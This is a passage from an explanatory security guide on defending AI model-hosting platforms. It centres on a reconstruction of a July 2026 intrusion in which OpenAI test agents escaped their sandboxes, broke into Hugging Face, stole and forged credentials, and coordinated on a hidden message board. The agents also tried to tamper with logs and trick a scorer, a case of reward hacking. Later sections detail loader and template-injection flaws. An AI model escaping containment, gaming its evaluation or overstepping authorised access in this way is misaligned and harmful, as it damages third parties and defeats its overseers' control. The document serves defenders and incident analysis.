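# Protecting AI model-hosting platforms from the models and agents that reach their systems

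## What an AI hosting platform runs and what it must protect

An AI hosting platform is an online service that stores machine-learning models and datasets for its users and often runs code on them. A model here is mostly a file of weights, the numbers learned in training. A dataset is a collection of text, images, tables or recordings that people use to train and test models. The best-known platform is run by the company Hugging Face, which calls its collection of models and datasets the Hub. Anyone can open an account and upload files, which other people can download, view in a browser, or run on machines that the platform provides.

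A hosting platform takes in strangers' files all day, whereas an ordinary company chooses the software that enters its servers. Some of the platform's services open those files or run them as programs. The platform also has production systems, the live servers, databases and keys that its real users depend on. It must keep strangers' files away from those systems while still doing something useful with the files. This separation failed in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI got from an uploaded dataset into Hugging Face's production systems.

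### Size and ownership

Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), says in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the platform now has more than 18 million users, more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that more than 200,000 companies use it. The figures are rounded, and Nvidia has a reason to promote the deal, but the order of magnitude is enough for security purposes. The models, datasets and applications add up to about 4.5 million items. If one in 100,000 were hostile, the platform would hold 45 hostile items, and no human staff could find them by reading everything.

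Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), about $11.9 billion of that would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining staff. As of 4 December, the deal still needed regulatory clearance, and Nvidia aimed to close it in the first half of 2027. Huang had left Nvidia's top post in November and returned on 1 December, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said this had not disrupted the plan.

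NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports, citing two unnamed people, that US Department of Justice officials want to know whether Nvidia would capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI". The officials are concerned about competition, but anyone who tampers with a file could also use a distribution point to spread it.

### Four services, and whose code each one runs

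A defender needs to know whose code runs in each service, whose machine it runs on, and what triggers it. These differ a good deal between services.

| Service | Whose code runs | On whose machine | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing repositories | The platform's | The platform's | An upload or a download |
| Previewing datasets | The platform's, reading a stranger's file | The platform's | An upload, or a visit to the dataset's page |
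| Serving models | Serving software, plus any code that the model's author ships with the weights | The platform's or an outside provider's | A user's request, or a customer starting a dedicated server |
| Running hosted applications | The uploader's | The platform's | The uploader starts the program; visitors' requests drive it |

Storage is the least dangerous of these for the platform. A repository is a folder with a recorded history of changes, and to store one the platform only needs to copy the files and record who owns them. Much of the risk passes to the people who download the files. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, cites Hugging Face's documentation to explain that users can load downloaded weights on their own infrastructure. According to the documentation, the platform scans repositories for malware, but users must still take care not to run malicious code. A scanner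 has to read files to check them, so even plain storage involves some processing.

The platform shows the first rows of a dataset as a table so that visitors can see its columns without downloading all of it. To make the table, a processing worker, a program that belongs to the platform, opens the stranger's file, works out its format and converts it. The worker isn't meant to run the uploader's code, but datasets sometimes come with instructions for reading them, such as a small loading program or a configuration file. A worker that follows these instructions without adequate checks will execute whatever the uploader wrote. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identifies two such weaknesses as the entry point for the intrusion: a dataset loader that accepted remote code, and a configuration file whose template could be used to inject commands. The company says it has fixed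 both.

Serving a model means loading its weights into a machine's memory and answering requests with it. Hugging Face also sells AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. Outside companies serve models to Hugging Face's users too. When they do, they own the machines and bear most of the risk to them, but the platform must still protect the account and credential behind each request.

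Platforms also run hosted applications, which Hugging Face calls Spaces. A user uploads a program, typically a web page where visitors can try out a model, and the platform runs it on its own machines. Running strangers' code is the purpose of the service rather than a bug to fix, so the platform can only control the environment in which the program runs.

### Weights and agents both need a program

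A file of model weights does nothing until a program loads it into memory, feeds in an input, carries out the arithmetic and turns the result into text or an image. The weights cannot read a disk or open a network connection on their own, so even a model with alarming abilities is harmless to the platform while it is in storage. Some file formats are an exception because they can carry executable code alongside the weights. The danger then comes from the code, regardless of what the model can do.

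An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can run commands, call services and act over many steps. It works in a loop in which the model produces text and a surrounding program checks whether that text contains a request to use a tool, such as a database query. If it does, the program runs the query, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. Without the database tool, the model could still write a query, but nothing would execute it. What an agent can reach depends on its tools, the credentials they use and the network around them.

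An operator who lists only the tools an agent is supposed to have will underestimate what it can do. An agent with a command line can read anything its process can read, including an old password that somebody left in a settings file. In the July intrusion, according to Hugging Face, the agents gained control of a machine and then "harvested cloud and cluster credentials" that no one had issued to them.

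### One dataset's path through the system

Suppose a biologist uploads a table describing 40,000 bird recordings. The steps below are typical of a large platform, though details vary.

Her upload arrives with an access token, a string of characters that proves which account it comes from. Tokens, passwords and keys are all credentials, which are secrets that prove identity or grant access. A web server checks the token, writes the file, still unopened, to bulk storage and adds an entry to the production database that records the repository, its owner and whether it is public.

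The platform now needs a machine to generate a preview. Large operators commonly manage their machines with Kubernetes, an open-source system. In Kubernetes, a cluster is a group of machines, called nodes, that one control system manages together. A pod is the smallest unit that the control system starts and stops, and it holds one or more running containers. A container is a packaged program that has its own view of the system, with its own files and its own list of running processes. The control system picks a node with spare capacity and starts a pod on it, where the processing worker begins to read the biologist's table. Other pods on the same node may be doing unrelated work.

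The containers on a node have separate views of the system, but they share a kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to memory, disk and the network. A flaw in the kernel, or a container with more privileges than it needs, can let a program escape its container and reach the node.

The worker also has credentials, because it must fetch the file from storage and save the finished preview. The network traffic it sends out is called egress, and egress control is the set of rules for where that traffic may go. For the bird table, the worker only needs to reach the platform's own storage. Some datasets list their images or sounds by web address, though, and a worker that fetches those has a reason to contact the wider internet. Once the worker has saved the preview, the control system can shut the pod down.

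If the file comes from an attacker instead of the biologist and makes the worker run code, the attacker starts with the worker's credentials, permitted egress and place on the node. Hugging Face reports that in the July intrusion, the agents went from the processing worker to node-level access, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The last step is lateral movement, the use of access to one system to gain access to another. Control of the node is valuable to an attacker because it usually gives access to the credentials of every pod running there, including pods that have nothing to do with datasets.

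### What an intruder could reach

Some of what a platform must protect is information that should stay secret. Some of it is public already and must stay unaltered.

- The production database records accounts, permissions and the ownership of repositories. An intruder who can read it learns about the users. One who can write to it could make a private repository public, or give an account to someone else.
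- Private repositories hold the models and data that companies have chosen not to publish, sometimes including personal data for which they answer in law.
- Customers' keys are credentials for other services, which users leave with the platform so that their hosted applications can call those services. A thief who takes them can carry the intrusion into companies whose own defences had no flaw.
- Signing keys are the secrets with which a service issues tokens. A stolen token opens one account until somebody revokes it. A stolen signing key lets the thief make new valid tokens, and revoking them one at a time is useless until the platform replaces the key.
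- The cluster's control system decides which programs run on which nodes and supplies them with credentials. Full control over it amounts to control over everything in the cluster.
- The integrity of public files matters because other people run them. A quiet change to a popular model would do its damage on the machines of those who downloaded it, where the platform has no view.

Different assets need different protections, and these can conflict. For example, a second copy of the database guards against deletion but gives a thief another place to steal the data from.

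Hugging Face reported on several of these in its disclosure of 16 July. It had found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services, and was still working out whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The verification is the stronger assurance because it implies that someone examined the files themselves, while a finding of no evidence is only as reliable as the logs behind it. The company also advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

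### Three routes of harm

These assets can be harmed in ways that call for different controls, so a good defence against one may not protect against the others.

An uploaded file can be used to attack the worker that opens it. The sender needs only an account and a file that the worker mishandles. The July intrusion took this route. The agents ran outside Hugging Face, in what the company called in its disclosure "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (a sandbox is a closed-off environment for running code), and the attack entered the platform as data. The defences are to prevent workers from executing anything they read and, in case that fails, to leave them with very little worth stealing.

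A hosted application or agent is already running on the platform, so it doesn't need to trick a worker. It can attack the control system or its neighbours on the node, and the platform has to contain it with isolation. It can also attack other people's systems from the platform's own network addresses. Isolation from the neighbours doesn't prevent this, so the platform needs egress control. I think attacks on outside systems are easier for any operator to neglect, since the victims are somebody else's customers.

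In the July incident, OpenAI's systems got past controls meant to cut them off from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests, Exame reports. The incident involved a failure of egress control at OpenAI and of upload handling at another company.

An agent with legitimate access can do damage without any break-in. Suppose a company gives an agent a database credential and asks it to remove duplicate records, but the agent misjudges what counts as a duplicate and deletes several thousand customers' records. Upload checks and container isolation would not stop this, because every command carried a valid credential. A more restricted credential, human approval for large deletions, and a backup that the agent's credential cannot erase would help. An attacker can also exploit the permissions the platform granted by planting instructions in a dataset's description, if an agent with database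 access reads and obeys them.

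## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran in a test environment at OpenAI. Hugging Face never hosted them. They reached it over the public internet, using ordinary user accounts and uploaded datasets. (In May, other OpenAI agents had put relay programs on the Hub, but OpenAI has found no link between those and the July intrusion.)

The two companies have published three main accounts. Hugging Face released a short disclosure on 16 July 2026 and a much longer reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. Two independent research firms published their own findings the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

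### The test and the base outside it

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more restricted form. The other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and agents running on it did most of the work. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to find a flaw in a program and build a working attack on it. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing this, to see the most they could do. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes without open internet access, but they got out and reached it.

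The agents then set up a base on Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing power. One of Modal's customers had put an application for testing code online without requiring a login, and the agents took control of its container and launched much of the attack from there. OpenAI quotes Modal's statement that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face added the same point to its own text on 29 July and described the application as an "unsecured, user-hosted public endpoint". According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an unknown third party had deployed the application and labelled it CyberGym, the name of another security test. CyberGym's original software doesn't have the opening that the agents used.

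Modal's statement is consistent with everything else the companies have published. Modal's isolation protected its other customers, but the hijacked application could still send traffic to Hugging Face.

The agents also used passwords and tokens that people had left in public. OpenAI reported on 28 July that the agents had used four accounts on four services, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). They used one account as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

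### Seventeen thousand actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, which it sorted into about 6,280 groups. The first action dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last from 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from its platform logs and the agents' own logs, some of which its staff retrieved from the outside base while fighting the intrusion. The total is a minimum because it includes only the actions investigators could recover.

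noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day.

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking around |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face, moving into its clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Company network, stolen credentials, source code |
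| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face. On 11 July they averaged one recovered action every eleven seconds, around the clock. Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed.

Many agents were involved, although the 27 July text refers only to "the agent". Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes that used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents had improvised the board inside OpenAI's systems, and an agent that found a credential could share it there with all the others.

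### The file-processing worker

The agents needed accounts to upload from. On 10 July, before anyone had broken into Hugging Face's systems, one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write permission, and posted the credentials on the message board.

At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset. Three minutes later, a production worker opened it to prepare a preview and returned the contents of some of its own local files. Some data formats let a file refer to content stored elsewhere, and the loader followed such an external reference to the worker's own disk. noze explains that Hugging Face had a list of permitted addresses for these references but checked only remote addresses against it, not local files. A loader that refused every local reference would have prevented this.

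In this first success, the worker displayed local files it had read, as it would display any dataset, without running any of the attackers' code. Those files included the worker's source code and credentials for the production environment. By 05:04 the credentials were on the message board.

The agents first ran a command on a worker at 16:07 the same day, using template injection, a flaw in which a program treats text from a user's file as instructions. The flaw was in the same data loader, so the worker's source code, which they had obtained that morning, may have helped them find it. Between obtaining the code and running the command, an agent used a separate flaw to make a worker return a small piece of neighbouring memory.

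The agents then installed a remote-control program and spread it. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production workers. Commands and results passed through a public dataset on the Hub, so the workers never had to contact a suspicious server. Such traffic is hard to detect because processing workers routinely read datasets.

### The node

The intrusion spread beyond the compromised worker's pod, which should have contained it, partly because Hugging Face's pods could reach the cloud metadata service. This service is an internal address where a rented machine can request its own temporary credentials, so code in a pod could obtain the credentials of the node it ran on. noze reports that Hugging Face blocked this access for all pods in the cluster after the incident.

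The other failure was excessive privilege. From a compromised worker, an agent used the cluster's own identity system to get into a more privileged program, and then gained root, or complete control, on the node. OpenAI confirms root access on at least one production node. According to noze's description of the timeline, the agent gained root at 19:53 UTC, less than four hours after the first command, and the agents later ran a self-restarting set of programs across eleven nodes. The figures of eleven nodes and 41 workers are compatible because one node can run many workers.

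Some of Hugging Face's permission limits worked. A GPT-5.6 agent that had obtained a node's temporary credentials could look up that node and its pod, but was denied access when it tried to list more of the cluster and read the secrets stored there. The agent got no further with those particular credentials because Hugging Face had scoped them tightly enough.

### The clusters

Late on 11 July the agents found a credential that Hugging Face had given too much access. It belonged to a connector, a shared program that staff use to manage several clusters. According to noze, somebody had mistakenly added the connector's account to the most powerful administrator group, so at 22:43 UTC the stolen credential gave the agents access to several internal clusters at once. A periodic check of that group's membership would have caught the mistake and required no knowledge of AI.

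OpenAI describes this step more narrowly. In its account, an agent read the connector's secret shortly before midnight and used it to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. The agent obtained administrator-level access to one cluster, but only to read its inventory. Early on 12 July, agents created a highly privileged pod in a connected sandbox cluster, with access to the host machine's files, and another pod in a different cluster. OpenAI nevertheless summarizes the result as administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters, which the agents reached in under 13 hours after first running code in a single worker pod. If that period began at 16:07 on 11 July, it ended at about 05:00 UTC on Sunday 12 July.

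The clusters stored secrets that gave access to other systems. The agents took credentials for production databases, tokens for the company's messaging platform, a private key for its code repositories, a cloud service key, and dozens of keys for other companies' services. They also recovered a signing key, which let them forge tokens. Each stolen credential stayed useful until it expired or Hugging Face replaced it.

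*Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against credential and key stores. That is a good record for access rules, but the agents still got into one secret object, which contained 136 keys. The refusals were of limited help because a single permission gave access to so many keys.

### The company network

One of the stolen secrets was a key that let anyone enrol a new machine in Hugging Face's VPN, a private network that connects the company's devices and internal services. noze reports that the agents enrolled a compromised node on the evening of 11 July. According to OpenAI, late on 12 July they also enrolled the hijacked application at Modal, which gave a machine owned by neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face access to Hugging Face's internal network.

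The network trusted any machine that had a key. A check on the device itself, or a key that could enrol only one known machine, would have stopped this. According to noze, the agents could reach 181 enrolled devices through a key intended for automated build jobs. Reaching a device over a network is different from logging in to it, so 181 is the number of devices exposed, not the number taken over.

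Hugging Face had placed some of its code repositories behind this network, which no longer protected them from the agents once the agents had joined it. The agents also had working tokens for the messaging platform. OpenAI lists the platform among the services they accessed but doesn't say which messages, if any, they read.

### The source code

Shortly before 01:00 UTC on 13 July, the agents copied four private repositories containing Hugging Face's source code. The code is intellectual property, and it can also help an attacker find other flaws.

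Later that day an agent changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to add changes to the main code. This set off the automated jobs that build and test new code. One job then contacted an outside address, and from this the agent could tell that its code had run. OpenAI reports that the change was never merged, released or deployed to production.

A published package containing altered code could have spread the intrusion to other people's computers. Hugging Face compared its published packages and container images with their expected digests, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. According to noze, they matched.

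noze also writes that the review turned up no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. That cannot be literally true if an agent altered a repository and opened a pull request from a branch, and noze itself mentions the pull request. *Plain English* words the finding more carefully: no unauthorised change *shipped*. The two companies' accounts agree on that narrower claim.

### The production database

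As of 20 July, Hugging Face had not publicly confirmed access to any database. Its disclosure had referred to "internal datasets", but Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described a breach of "internal databases" that day.

The later accounts confirmed it, within limits. OpenAI reports that compromised workers sent back "bounded" results from the dataset server's database, which supports the preview service. On the morning of 12 July the agents began mapping the network names of Hugging Face's production database cluster, and that afternoon they obtained production database credentials. noze reports that the agents read the dataset server's database but never wrote to it, and that network traffic records rule out bulk extraction.

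OpenAI's report describes no query against the records of accounts, permissions and repository ownership, the most sensitive data a hosting platform keeps. It also does not show that such a query was impossible, and the agents had database credentials, a partial map and access to the internal network. *Plain English* adds that the findings of no bulk extraction and no writes apply to the nodes Hugging Face examined.

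### Customers' data

Hugging Face says the intrusion affected five datasets of customer content, whose names and files suggest a connection to the ExploitGym and CyberGym tests. The company first wrote that these datasets contained the tests' solutions, as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* repeated this. Hugging Face later withdrew the statement and no longer claims that the datasets contained verified answers. The only customer records that the agents read were metadata about search queries to the dataset server.

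OpenAI's report gives more detail on the data the agents took. One agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing key to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. Another took a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Others copied a small number of rows from a private dataset and read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models. OpenAI doesn't specify whether all of this falls within Hugging Face's five datasets.

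The agents seem to have stopped at five private repositories because the rest had nothing to do with the test. An intruder who can forge tokens can probably open many more, so the small total is weak evidence of how strong the defences were.

### What "no evidence" covers

The strongest evidence for the reassuring findings is the comparison of package fingerprints, which would reveal a change no matter who made it. The traffic records show how much data was transferred, so they can rule out the copying of a whole database but not of a few hundred rows.

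A search of logs is weaker still, because the agents encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding. If the company had stopped at the simple scan, it could have reported in good faith that it had no evidence that the other three quarters were stolen.

There is outside evidence that data left. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence team reports finding two public Hugging Face repositories in which the agents stored material. The team catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, including stolen files with their contents largely intact, so at least one party besides OpenAI and Hugging Face obtained copies. The uploads cover only eight and a half hours, from the afternoon of 11 July to early on 12 July. Nobody has established who else downloaded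 from the repositories, or how much of the encrypted material they could read.

### How the accounts changed

| Subject | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 27 July | OpenAI, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| First way in | Two flaws that let a dataset run code | A flaw that exposed local files, then one that ran code | The same order, with about eleven and a half hours between them |
| Attacker | Autonomous agents, model unknown | "The agent", run on OpenAI models | Many agents, run on two models |
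| Database | Not mentioned | One internal database read, no writes found | Credentials taken, limited results returned |
| Customer content | Still under assessment | Five datasets and search metadata | Private rows and archives, no total given |
| Source code | Published software clean | Write access obtained, nothing unauthorised shipped | Four private repositories copied, one altered without a merge |

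On 16 July, Hugging Face described both flaws as ways to run code. According to the later accounts, the intrusion began with a file-reading flaw that exposed production credentials without running any code. Another platform that relied only on the July disclosure might have stopped its workers from executing uploaded code but still let them expose their secrets.

Most of the other changes reflect what each company could see. Hugging Face had the traces on its own systems but couldn't tell who had sent the agents. OpenAI had records of what the agents did on its side but didn't connect them with Hugging Face until 20 July. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the first disclosure the victim's view and credits OpenAI with adding, on 21 July, the part that Hugging Face couldn't supply.

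Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts still differ on when the agents first had root access to the outside application. Hugging Face's reconstruction, as relayed by noze and *Plain English*, puts their first command with root privileges at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI's first confirmed root access is at 11:34. The companies worked from different logs, either of which may have gaps, so the times are less certain than their precision suggests. The difference of a few hours doesn't change the overall course of events.

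Both companies also have reputations at stake. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The independent investigators examined how the agents behaved rather than the damage at Hugging Face. For most of that damage, the public still depends on accounts from Hugging Face and from OpenAI, whose agents caused it.

### Why the agents did it

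Both companies concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Agents in several separate runs inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks and went looking for it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as its designers intended.

ExploitGym made cheating more likely because some of its tasks may be impossible. In OpenAI's testing, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. During training, the research model had sometimes received rewards for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which reinforced the habit.

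According to Hugging Face, the agents wanted to steal solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) complicates this account. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the investigation. In Greenblatt's summary, the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer, the program that marks the answers, into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs along the way. If so, the agents often did not lack a correct answer, and material at Hugging Face could have been valuable for what it revealed about the scoring.

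Either way, the goal was a better score. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it called a destructive cloud function, it used a mode that only simulates the result. That is fairly good evidence against sabotage, but it doesn't make the agents harmless, since they also created administrator-level pods, forged tokens and altered a repository without simulating anything.

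Six days is a short time to study 1,200 agents, and OpenAI chose which dates counted as part of the incident. But OpenAI, Hugging Face and the investigators all attributed the intrusion to some form of cheating, and the files the agents took fit that explanation.

### Familiar weaknesses or a new kind of attacker

In the passage quoted in skybrian-links, Hugging Face lists four weaknesses in its defences: unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. It accepts that a capable human could have exploited them too. This admission is more credible because the company had a strong incentive to blame an unstoppable new adversary but didn't. noze agrees, and considers the connector's excessive rights, the readable signing key and the stray VPN key more important than any novel software flaw.

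OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation, and argues that defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. OpenAI is less impartial here, because an unprecedented attacker makes its own containment failure look more forgivable. But one of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, takes a similar view and calls the attack "a major warning shot".

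The course of the intrusion gives this second reading some support. On 11 July one agent extracted a production credential and posted it. An agent working on a separate test then used it to obtain credentials for cloud storage, and another used a posted credential to read protected rows. A GPT-5.6 agent reproduced the template injection on a different worker. Each agent's sandbox was short-lived, but the discoveries outlasted it, so cutting off any single agent would have achieved little. Human attackers share tools and passwords too, but they would struggle to keep hundreds of attempts going through a weekend and to abandon most of them with so little loss.

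Schneier on Security raises the question of why nobody has charged OpenAI under US computer-crime law, and compares the case with the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that got out and copied itself across the early internet in 1988. Unlike the worm, which repeated the methods its author had written into it, these agents changed their approach when something failed.

One incident cannot show how often this will happen. OpenAI had removed its usual safeguards, and its later experiments suggest that the software and instructions around its public products can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself. The safeguards would also do little to protect a hosting platform from someone who wants an attack and deliberately leaves them off.

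Hugging Face's interpretation is more useful to defenders for deciding what to fix. Inside its systems, the agents mainly exploited flaws that known controls could have prevented, including a file reference that the loader should have rejected and an account in the wrong administrator group. OpenAI's interpretation is more useful for deciding how soon to fix such flaws. A mistaken permission that might once have gone unnoticed for years gave these agents access to several clusters on the day they entered.

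## Accepting uploaded models and datasets safely

When a file arrives, a platform decides whether to accept its format, scans it, opens it to make a preview, publishes it, and takes it down if it turns out to be harmful. In July the preview step failed when a worker followed a reference inside one dataset and later ran text from another as a template. The formats a platform accepts largely determine how hard the later steps are.

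### Formats that run code on loading

To share a model, its author has to turn objects in a running program's memory into a file, a step called serialization. Loading the file reverses this step. Python's standard tool for both is pickle, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader carries out in order. Most build ordinary objects such as lists and numbers, but others import a function already installed on the machine and call it with arguments from the file. A pickle can't contain its own functions, but this is little protection because Python has built-in functions that run any text as code.

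Loading the model is enough to trigger the attack, even if the victim never uses it. Python's maintainers can't simply remove the function calls that make this possible, because legitimate models need them to rebuild complicated objects.

Pickle is also still common, so a platform that banned it now would break a lot of legitimate work. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The most popular one came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

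Some repositories carry code more openly. A dataset's loading script and the Python files that define an unusual model can do whatever the uploader wants once someone runs them. PyTorch Hub, a sharing service for the PyTorch framework, runs such code by design. It downloads a repository and executes the loading code inside without any automated scan, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). A platform's own workers should never run such scripts, because a preview is not worth the risk.

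### What safetensors changes

Hugging Face developed the Safetensors format to store weights and very little else. A file contains arrays of numbers and a description of each array's name, type and shape. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a loader that follows the specification has no code to execute.

However, the program that loads the weights also needs the model's architecture, the code that determines which numbers to multiply with which. For common designs, this code comes from a well-known library, but for unusual ones it may come from the same stranger who uploaded the weights. Digregorio and colleagues point out that whoever loads the model must then still trust that stranger, for the code instead of the weights.

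A compromise is to keep using pickle with a loader that permits only approved functions, although this blocks some harmless files. PickleBall, a research loader that works out which functions each library needs, blocked every malicious file in its developers' test but also refused 51 of 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues report that 36 of those 51 were versions of YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models.

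A platform can set different rules for storing files and processing them. It can store pickle files without opening them, and limit previews, conversions and other automatic processing to formats that hold only data.

### Data that a loader turns back into code

Formats that hold only data are safer, but several have still let attackers run code. Keras, a widely used library, saves a model as an archive containing a description in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The description lists the model's layers by name, and the loader fetches the Python object that matches each name. Digregorio and colleagues found that the loader barely checked these objects, so an attacker could name a function unrelated to neural networks and the loader would run it.

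Keras's maintainers responded with an allowlist of modules from which the loader could import. The researchers got around it by using functions inside Keras itself, so the maintainers restricted imports again, to objects of one designated type. A third, simpler flaw was that Keras silently ignored its safe mode setting when a user loaded a model in an older format.

The same researchers found three more flaws in Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced as a safer way to share models. In two of them, the safety check examined one part of the description while the loader acted on another. In the third, a function that writes model documentation silently switched to a pickle-based loader if the file wasn't in the expected format. All six flaws allowed code execution, and the maintainers of both libraries have since fixed them. Google's security team told the researchers that a truly safe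 mode in Python "isn't really possible", because models are code.

Users seem to trust the "safe mode" label. In the researchers' survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with loading a stranger's Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on. The difference is large, though the sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts.

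A format's risk depends on how much it can express. ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, describes a model using a limited set of predefined operations, which limits what an attacker can do. TensorFlow's own format permits operations that read files and use the network, and its developers warn against loading untrusted models. A platform that accepts formats like TensorFlow's should treat them like pickle, regardless of how the files are structured.

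### Parsers that follow references

A parser is the part of a program that reads a file and works out its structure. It can cause harm without running any of the uploader's code, as happened in the first step of the July intrusion. That step involved HDF5, a file format scientists use for large tables of measurements. Heber (2026), who directs the group that maintains HDF5, explains that an HDF5 file may store its raw data elsewhere and contain only a reference to it.

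This is useful to a laboratory that reads its own files. On a hosting platform, however, a stranger writes the reference, and the platform's worker process follows it with its own permissions.

Heber stresses that HDF5 behaved as documented. The July fix changed Hugging Face's processing software, not the HDF5 library, so a platform can't fix this weakness by keeping its libraries up to date. It has to review the documentation of every format it accepts and turn off the features that access anything outside the file.

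For HDF5, Heber recommends rejecting external storage unless the service needs it, and running the reader with as few file permissions as possible. He advises the same caution for links to other files, virtual datasets assembled from several sources, and plugins that load while the file is being read. An inspection service should report that a file has outside references without opening them. The HDF Group also wants a profile for untrusted files that denies such access by default. This would help because each platform now has to find the dangerous features itself.

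An archive such as a zip file stores a name for each file inside it, and an extractor that doesn't check those names may follow one out of the intended folder and overwrite a file elsewhere. This weakness is called archive slip, and Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* lists it among the threats the company added to its scanner. The extractor should work out each file's final location and refuse any file that would land outside the intended folder. It should also cap the total unpacked size, because a small archive can expand until it fills the disk.

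### Settings treated as templates

A template is text with gaps that a program fills in. For example, a dataset's configuration file might contain the pattern "Recording {number}" for labelling its rows. The platform could replace {number} with 1, 2, 3 and so on, but many programs use a full template engine, which can also evaluate expressions and call functions. If the platform gives the uploader's pattern to such an engine, the uploader is in effect writing a small program for the platform to run. Heber identifies the engine in the July case as Jinja2, a common one for Python.

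Platforms are safest when they write every template themselves and accept only values from uploaders. If uploaders must supply their own templates, plain substitution from a fixed list of names is enough.

A strict schema also helps. It lists the fields a configuration file may contain, with the type and maximum length of each, and the platform rejects any file with a field that isn't on the list. But a schema that only checks types wouldn't have stopped the July attack, because a malicious template is valid text. The schema would also have to restrict what that text may contain, for example to letters, digits and a few approved names in braces.

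### Converting files in a disposable environment

Even with these features disabled, a parser may have ordinary bugs, and a malformed file could exploit one to take over the worker. A platform can limit the damage by opening each untrusted file only once. It starts a temporary environment without useful credentials or network access, converts the file there into a simple format such as safetensors or a plain table, and destroys the environment. Every later service reads the converted copy. (How to build such an environment is the subject of the next section.)

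An attacker whose uploaded file compromises the platform's converter also controls the converted copy. A separate program should therefore check that copy against the simple format's rules before anything else reads it. This is much easier than checking the original.

Conversion takes computing time and fails on models whose structure the simple format can't express. It also changes the file, so users who need the exact original must still download it at their own risk.

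### The scanners on the Hub

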